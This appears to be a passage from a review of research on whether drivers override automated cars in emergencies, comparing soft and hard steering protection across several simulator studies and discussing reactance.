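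A driver's choice may not reflect their preference when they have very little time. In another experiment in the review, 32 drivers had 2 s to respond in poor visibility. Some had to hit either five pedestrians or one, and only 43% hit the one. Others could avoid the five without hitting anyone, but only 62.5% did. The rest presumably did not want to hit five people, and probably saw the way out too late or failed to steer towards it.

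### Reacting first and choosing later

For the master's thesis *Dynamic Modeling of the Human-Autonomy Collaboration in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems (ADAS)*, Moran (2024) gave 36 people a steering wheel and pedals. In each of 12 trials, a simulated car drove itself towards two pedestrians who stepped into the road 35 m ahead. Participants had almost 3 s before impact, allowing for the simulation running slightly slow. Moran halved the braking strength so that participants would have to choose whom to hit.

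Labels above the pedestrians identified them as, for example, a judge, an orphan or a terrorist. The labels came from research on psychological value theory, the idea that people assign different values to different lives and compare those values when they have to choose. In earlier questionnaires, people took longer to decide when the two values were close. Moran expected drivers to react more slowly in these cases too.

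The difference in value between the pedestrians had no detectable effect on reaction time (F(2, 322) = 0.07, p = 0.935), but it did affect whom drivers hit (F(4, 320) = 6.03, p = 0.0001). When the pedestrian on the left had a much higher value, drivers hit the one on the right in 81% of trials. When the values were reversed, this fell to 41%. Drivers also tended to stay in their lane regardless of the labels, and a wall on the left may have made them favour the right.

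Moran's explanation is that drivers braked or steered as soon as they saw the labels, and only then decided whom to hit. In a questionnaire, a single key press is both the reaction and the choice, but in the simulator, reaction time measured only the first movement. The result therefore does not contradict the theory, which might still predict when drivers make their final choice. It also fits the experiment with the oncoming car, where the other car's path affected only drivers' later braking and steering.

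In Moran's simulator, pressing the brake by more than a tenth or turning the wheel against the motor for 0.1 s switched the automation off, so a driver could be counted as overriding the car before deciding what to do instead. Moran told participants to take over when an emergency was imminent, so the thesis cannot show how many would have chosen to override without that instruction. He also excluded reactions faster than 0.4 s as anticipation, which may have removed some reflexes.

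After a few trials, participants learned that braking early could save both pedestrians. Many then braked early to avoid choosing between them, although Moran had asked them to wait for the labels. Several said the simulation felt like a video game.

### Do stated choices predict what drivers do?

Tolmeijer and colleagues object to using dilemma surveys, including their own, as a guide to real traffic. Such surveys usually present two options with known outcomes and give people as long as they like to choose. Real drivers have more options, do not know what will happen, and have to act while the situation is still changing. People also often behave differently from how they say they will. Even a small change to the survey affected the results, as respondents who could say they had no preference did so in 19% of answers.

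Ju and Kim accept that their results may differ from what people would do on the road. They argue that such emergencies are almost impossible to test safely in reality, and that their survey can serve as a baseline for virtual reality experiments. This is a reasonable defence of the survey as a first step, but the 88% is still not a prediction of how many drivers would override a car.

People's choices in virtual reality can differ from what they say they would do. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 40 people faced a version of the trolley problem where the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge. Of those who read about it, 10% said they would push him, but 70% of those who experienced it in virtual reality did. In traffic dilemmas, however, two other studies found little difference between text and virtual reality. Surveys may therefore be a fair guide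 to whom people would rather save on the road, but they are a much weaker guide to whether a driver would take the wheel in time.

| Study | Time available | Who could avoid the harm | Measure of threat | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Kim | No specific limit | Nobody, according to the question | None; the people at risk varied | 88% when the driver would die, 59% when the pedestrians would |
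| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 15 s or no limit | Nobody | None | None; people judged what the car should do |
| Moran | Almost 3 s | Nobody by design, but early braking could work | None | No free choice; drivers had to take over |

Ju and Kim's survey suggests that many people want control even when they cannot prevent harm, so unavoidable harm alone does not seem to remove the wish to override. But the survey did not include an avoidable collision for comparison, so it cannot show whether that wish is weaker when a collision is unavoidable. The survey does show that the wish depends on who is in danger. But danger to oneself is not the same as perceived threat, and the survey did not compare different time limits, so it cannot test whether threat changes the effect of time. None of the three studies measured reflexive interference.

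More recent work leaves these gaps open. The Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* reports a 2025 experiment in which 48 people in virtual reality had 5 s to respond to a sinkhole. They could drive on and die, or endanger either three pedestrians or two people in an oncoming car. The experiment used only one time limit, so it cannot show what more time would change. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) reports which automated cars 1,032 Koreans would prefer to adopt, depending partly on whether the car protects the driver or the pedestrian. These preferences may not predict overrides, since a person might well buy a car that protects pedestrians and still take the wheel when it heads for a cliff.

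A more realistic simulation would bring researchers closer to an answer, but it could traumatise participants. Some critics cited in Pucci and Gagliardi's review argue that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to put them through a simulation that feels real.

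## Whether the car should ignore the driver's input

Most students in the Seoul survey wanted to take the wheel even in a scenario where doing so could not prevent a death. Engineers have to decide whether a car should let drivers do this. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) contrasts soft protection, such as a stiffened wheel that the driver can still turn with more force, with hard protection, in which the car ignores the driver's input.

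Inagaki also distinguishes failing to do something necessary from doing something dangerous. Automatic braking and last-second swerves are for drivers who have failed to act, so the car acts first and the driver may then oppose it. When a driver steers towards an occupied lane, the car is reacting to her, and she overrides it by continuing to steer. Blocking a lane change is probably also easier for the car than choosing a swerve, because it only has to detect that the lane is occupied. If it blocks a safe lane change by mistake, the driver usually just spends a few more seconds behind a slower vehicle.

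### A lane change towards an unseen vehicle

*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers were about to change lanes while another vehicle was in their blind spot. The car either sounded an alert, made the steering wheel harder to turn or cancelled the driver's steering.

Cancelling the driver's steering prevented more collisions than making the wheel heavier, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems. The alert and the heavier wheel were almost equally good at preventing collisions, perhaps because both left the decision to a driver who could not see the other vehicle. An English-language paper, *Design and evaluation of steering protection for avoiding collisions* (2013), appears to describe the same comparison.

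The abstracts don't give the number of drivers or collisions, so the size of the advantage is unclear. "As acceptable" may mean only that the ratings did not differ significantly. In a small experiment, that would be weak evidence that drivers don't mind losing control.

### Hazards the car cannot detect

Hard protection depends on the car detecting every relevant hazard. Alzamili's doctoral thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (2020), describes a 2016 simulator experiment that tested what happens when the car misses one. Alzamili usually publishes as Husam Muslim and later led the study of cars waiting behind a parked vehicle.

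The 48 drivers travelled at 80 km/h and had to overtake a vehicle doing 70 km/h. The car intervened if they steered more than about 2° towards a vehicle that was within 5 m of them or less than 2 s from a collision with them. For half of the drivers, it sounded an alert and raised the torque needed to turn the steering wheel from 1 to 9.6 Nm, which is a force of about 50 N at the rim. For the other half, it disconnected the steering wheel and kept the car in its lane, though they could still brake and accelerate.

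Each driver met four hazards. The car could detect two of them, both vehicles in the blind spot, but it could not handle the other two. In one of those, a car approached from behind at 100 km/h and the system did not react. In the other, the system blocked the lane change because of a motorbike in the blind spot, and then the vehicle ahead suddenly stopped. Braking alone was almost never enough, so the driver had to steer.

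| Hazard | Type of collision | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's abilities | With a vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Within the system's abilities | With the vehicle ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's abilities | With a vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Beyond the system's abilities | With the vehicle ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

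The six collisions in the first row probably happened because drivers kept steering against the heavier wheel. If so, drivers overrode a correct intervention in at least 12% of cases. The share could be higher, because other drivers may have done the same and narrowly missed the other vehicle.

The 20 collisions in the last row show that hard protection has risks. They may have happened partly because the system was slow to return control. After the danger in the next lane had passed, it waited three seconds before reconnecting the wheel, and a car at 80 km/h covers 67 m in that time. A system that returned control immediately might have had fewer collisions.

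If all collisions count equally, hard protection led to 4 fewer collisions than soft protection when the system could handle the hazard and 8 more when it could not. Hard protection would therefore be safer if the system could handle more than two in three hazards. This limit is very rough because Muslim designed the stopping-vehicle scenario to require the steering that hard protection prevents.

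One researcher had expected drivers to trust and accept assistance as long as they kept final authority. Instead, when the system could handle the hazard, drivers accepted hard protection, which they could not override, more than soft protection, which they could. When the system could not handle the hazard, they accepted soft protection more. Acceptance seems to have depended at least partly on whether the system had just helped them.

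### Taking control only when the driver cannot see

A second experiment, from the winter of 2017–18, tested an adaptive system that combined the two designs. It disconnected the wheel if the other vehicle was in the blind spot and stiffened it if the driver could see the vehicle. Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared this system with each design alone and with no assistance, using four groups of ten drivers, who each met four hazards. In 40 events per group, there were 27 collisions without assistance, 10 with soft protection, 5 with the adaptive system and none with hard protection.

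Drivers trusted the adaptive system significantly more than hard protection, although the adaptive system was less safe. But the car could detect every hazard in the experiment, which favoured hard protection.

Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, then followed 42 people who drove with the adaptive system over a month in 2018. In the first week they drove without it, and in the second they used it after reading a short manual:

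| Where the other vehicle was | What the system did | Crashes without it | Crashes in the first week with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly visible through the windscreen | Stiffened the wheel to 5 Nm | 8 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Partly visible in the mirror | Stiffened the wheel to 7 Nm | 13 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| Farther behind, approaching fast | Stiffened the wheel to 9.6 Nm and slowed the car | 21 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
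| In the blind spot | Disconnected the wheel | 35 of 42 | 9 of 42 |

The stiffened wheel almost eliminated crashes with vehicles right beside the driver, but it barely helped against the fast car, even though the resistance was strongest in that case. That car was 0.9 to 1.2 s behind, which is 25 to 33 m at 100 km/h. With a speed difference of 20 km/h, it would close that gap in about 4.5 to 6 s. Drivers could see the car in the mirror but tended to underestimate its speed, so they probably overrode the system because they perceived less threat than it had detected.

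Muslim and Itoh did not ask drivers how threatened they felt. They counted a crash whenever the time to collision fell below 1 s. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, the other car could still be 5 m away, so some of the 16 crashes may have been near misses. Hard protection left drivers in control of their speed, and Muslim and Itoh attribute the nine crashes in the blind-spot scenario to this.

With training, total crashes fell from 26 to 8 in the third week and to none in the fourth. But drivers met the same four hazards every week, so they may have learned to expect them. Their ratings of trust and acceptance rose in the third week but fell again in the fourth, even though nobody crashed that week (p = 0.0501).

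### Cancelling the steering while the car brakes

UN Regulation No 157 sets the rules for Level 3 automated lane keeping systems. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, report that the regulation is in force in more than 50 contracting parties. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h if the system can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. Some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing limited demand and high costs among other reasons.

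When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre that avoids the crash or makes it less severe. Drivers can normally override these systems, but a driver who swerves during emergency braking may hit a vehicle in the next lane.

In a simulator experiment with 42 people, described in *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre*, Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka (2024) tested how people feel when a Level 3 car brakes in an emergency and cancels their attempt to override it by steering. When there was a vehicle in the next lane, 4 of 8 people were slightly satisfied or satisfied with the system. When the lane was free, 7 of 10 were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied.

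The abstract does not explain why these groups are so small. Perhaps only 18 of the 42 drivers (43%) tried to override the car by steering and therefore noticed the cancellation. The satisfaction comparison also depends heavily on the other three people with a free lane. The difference would be significant if none of them were satisfied (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test), but could easily be due to chance if all of them were (p ≈ 0.63).

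The direction of the effect makes sense because, when a lane was free, the car kept drivers from taking what may have looked like a good way out. Drivers on the simulated motorway likewise overrode the car more than twice as often when the lane to their left was free.

### A car that takes over from its driver

*Designing a Guardian Angel*, a 2018 paper by Maurer, Erbach and colleagues in a German research project, examines a car that overrides a person who is driving manually. The 24 participants came from the engineering company Bosch, which also employed some of the researchers, and from a nearby university. All but one said they had a high affinity for technology.

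In one drive, a police car crossed at high speed just as the participant pulled out at a junction. The car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. In another, participants were using a smartphone at the experimenter's request and missed a turning. The car braked hard and turned left, which only saved them a detour. Half the participants heard beeps during these interventions, and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

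Participants rated their workload from 0 to 100. The average was 39.0 with beeps and 37.8 with speech in the police-car drive, and 58.3 with beeps and 52.3 with speech in the missed-turn drive. Neither difference between beeps and speech was significant. The missed-turn drive was probably more demanding because of the phone. Both drives included an override, so the ratings cannot show how much of the workload came from losing control. Maurer and colleagues found that participants held inconsistent ethical views about automated driving.

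| Experiment | Time available | Who could avoid the collision | Measure of threat | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itoh and Inagaki | Not given in the abstract | Driver, by staying in lane; car, by cancelling her steering | None in the abstract | Not given in the abstract |
| Alzamili, hazards within the system's abilities | Gap of 5 m or TTC of 2 s at most | Driver, by staying in lane; car, under hard protection | Ratings of risk | At least 12% under soft protection, judging by collisions |
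| Muslim and Itoh, fast car, second week | TTC of about 4.5 to 6 s | Driver, by staying in lane | None | Up to 38%, judging by crashes |
| Kuriyama and colleagues | Not given in the abstract | Probably the car, by braking | None in the abstract | Cancelled by the car; perhaps 43% tried |
| Maurer and colleagues, police car | No advance warning | Car | None; workload ratings | Not reported |

### Who should have the last word

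One argument for letting the driver override the car is that the car can be wrong. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?), writes that hard protection, which the driver cannot override, works if the machine's judgement is guaranteed never to be wrong. He then imagines a petrol tanker braking suddenly in front of the driver. If she cannot stop in time, she might reasonably prefer scraping a car in the next lane to hitting the tanker, but a system that only checks whether that lane is free would stop her from steering into it.

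Responsibility is another reason to let drivers override the car. The Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and it seems unfair to blame a driver for a crash that her car's automation kept her from preventing. Under the guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a national programme that began in 1991, drivers should be able to override assistance systems. Inagaki also notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it may prevent fewer of their errors.

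Drivers may also be more alert than Level 3 rules require. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself through real traffic jams. The assessors were allowed to look away, but they generally kept watching the traffic and stayed ready to act. A driver who is watching the road can notice when the car makes a mistake. However, the assessors were experts on short drives, and the study did not test emergencies.

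The argument for ignoring the driver's input is that a right to override is of little use without time to judge. Inagaki notes that drivers can ignore a warning because of a reasonable but wrong interpretation. He considers it unrealistic to expect a driver to notice what the car is doing when it brakes in an emergency, evaluate it, decide and act within a few seconds. Drivers who override in the last second are mainly acting on reflex. On the German test track, disconnecting the steering wheel prevented nearly all of the crashes. Maurer and colleagues go further and argue that ethics requires a car to intervene when it has detected a threat and found a way to avoid it.

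One worry is that drivers will rely on a machine with this authority and stop paying attention. Inagaki doubts this for emergency systems. They act for only a few seconds, so a driver would gain almost nothing by relying on them and would be risking her life on a system she has rarely seen work. But Muslim and Itoh report that their drivers assumed the systems were completely reliable, and that the drivers had the most collisions in 2016, when they were most likely to overestimate the systems. Drivers may therefore trust an emergency system too much without having decided to rely on it.

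Soft protection also does not guarantee the control its supporters want. Few drivers with the stiff wheel avoided a collision when the car swerved by mistake, and most did not cancel the phantom braking. Engineers could make overriding easier, but then drivers would also override the system by reflex more often.

The better design therefore depends on how much time there is and who can see the hazard. A driver who has several seconds and can see the hazard has a fair chance of correcting the car, although she may still misjudge the hazard, as with the fast car in the mirror. If she has less than a second or cannot see the other vehicle, her input gives the car little new information. Ignoring it then seems reasonable if the car's sensors are reliable and it returns control quickly.

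### A threat to freedom

Perceived threat has so far meant danger to life or health. A driver whose car ignores her input may also feel that it is threatening her freedom. Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to restore a threatened freedom. It can make people do what someone has tried to stop them from doing, so a driver might push against the wheel because the car is resisting, even if she has no strong view about the manoeuvre.

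Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, describe two ways to measure reactance. One is to ask people about anger and negative thoughts. The other is to compare how often they take a necessary action with and without the system. Behaviour is reactant if

P(action | necessary, with system) < P(action | necessary, without system)

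In the winter 2017–18 experiment, drivers needed to abandon the lane change. Judging by collisions, they did so in time in 13 of 40 events without assistance (33%) and in 30 of 40 with the stiffened wheel (75%). On average, drivers complied with the wheel, though a few may have pushed harder because of it.

This test does not work for hard protection, because the car keeps to its lane whatever the driver wants. In the 2016 study, when the hazard was beyond the system's abilities, drivers with a disconnected wheel turned it further than those with a stiffened one. This could be reactance, but the drivers may also have been confused or steering to avoid the vehicle that stopped ahead.

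Boos and colleagues count a response as reactance only if the person has perceived and understood the signal. Most resistance to last-second swerves therefore doesn't count, since few drivers in the German simulator noticed that the car had steered. Reactance needs time, so it is more likely to contribute to deliberate overrides than to reflexive interference.

There is little evidence on reactance in emergencies. The experiments on hard protection and on the car that overrides its driver measured trust, acceptance, satisfaction, feelings of control and workload, but report no measure of reactance. The workload questionnaire that Maurer and colleagues used includes a frustration rating, which is close to a measure of reactance. Frustration ratings did not differ significantly between beeps and speech, but people can be frustrated by a missed turning as well as by a car that takes over. Dissatisfaction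 with cancelled steering is also ambiguous, since a driver may object to losing control or think that swerving would have worked better.

Reactance may do more harm after an emergency than during it, if annoyed drivers switch the system off. In the experiment from the winter of 2017–18, drivers collided in 67.5% of events without assistance, 25% with soft protection and none with hard protection. If some drivers switched off hard protection and everyone kept soft protection, the two designs would lead to equally many collisions when

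0.675 × share who switch it off = 0.25

which gives a share of 37%. With more drivers than that switching it off, soft protection would prevent more collisions, even though it is the weaker system in any single emergency.
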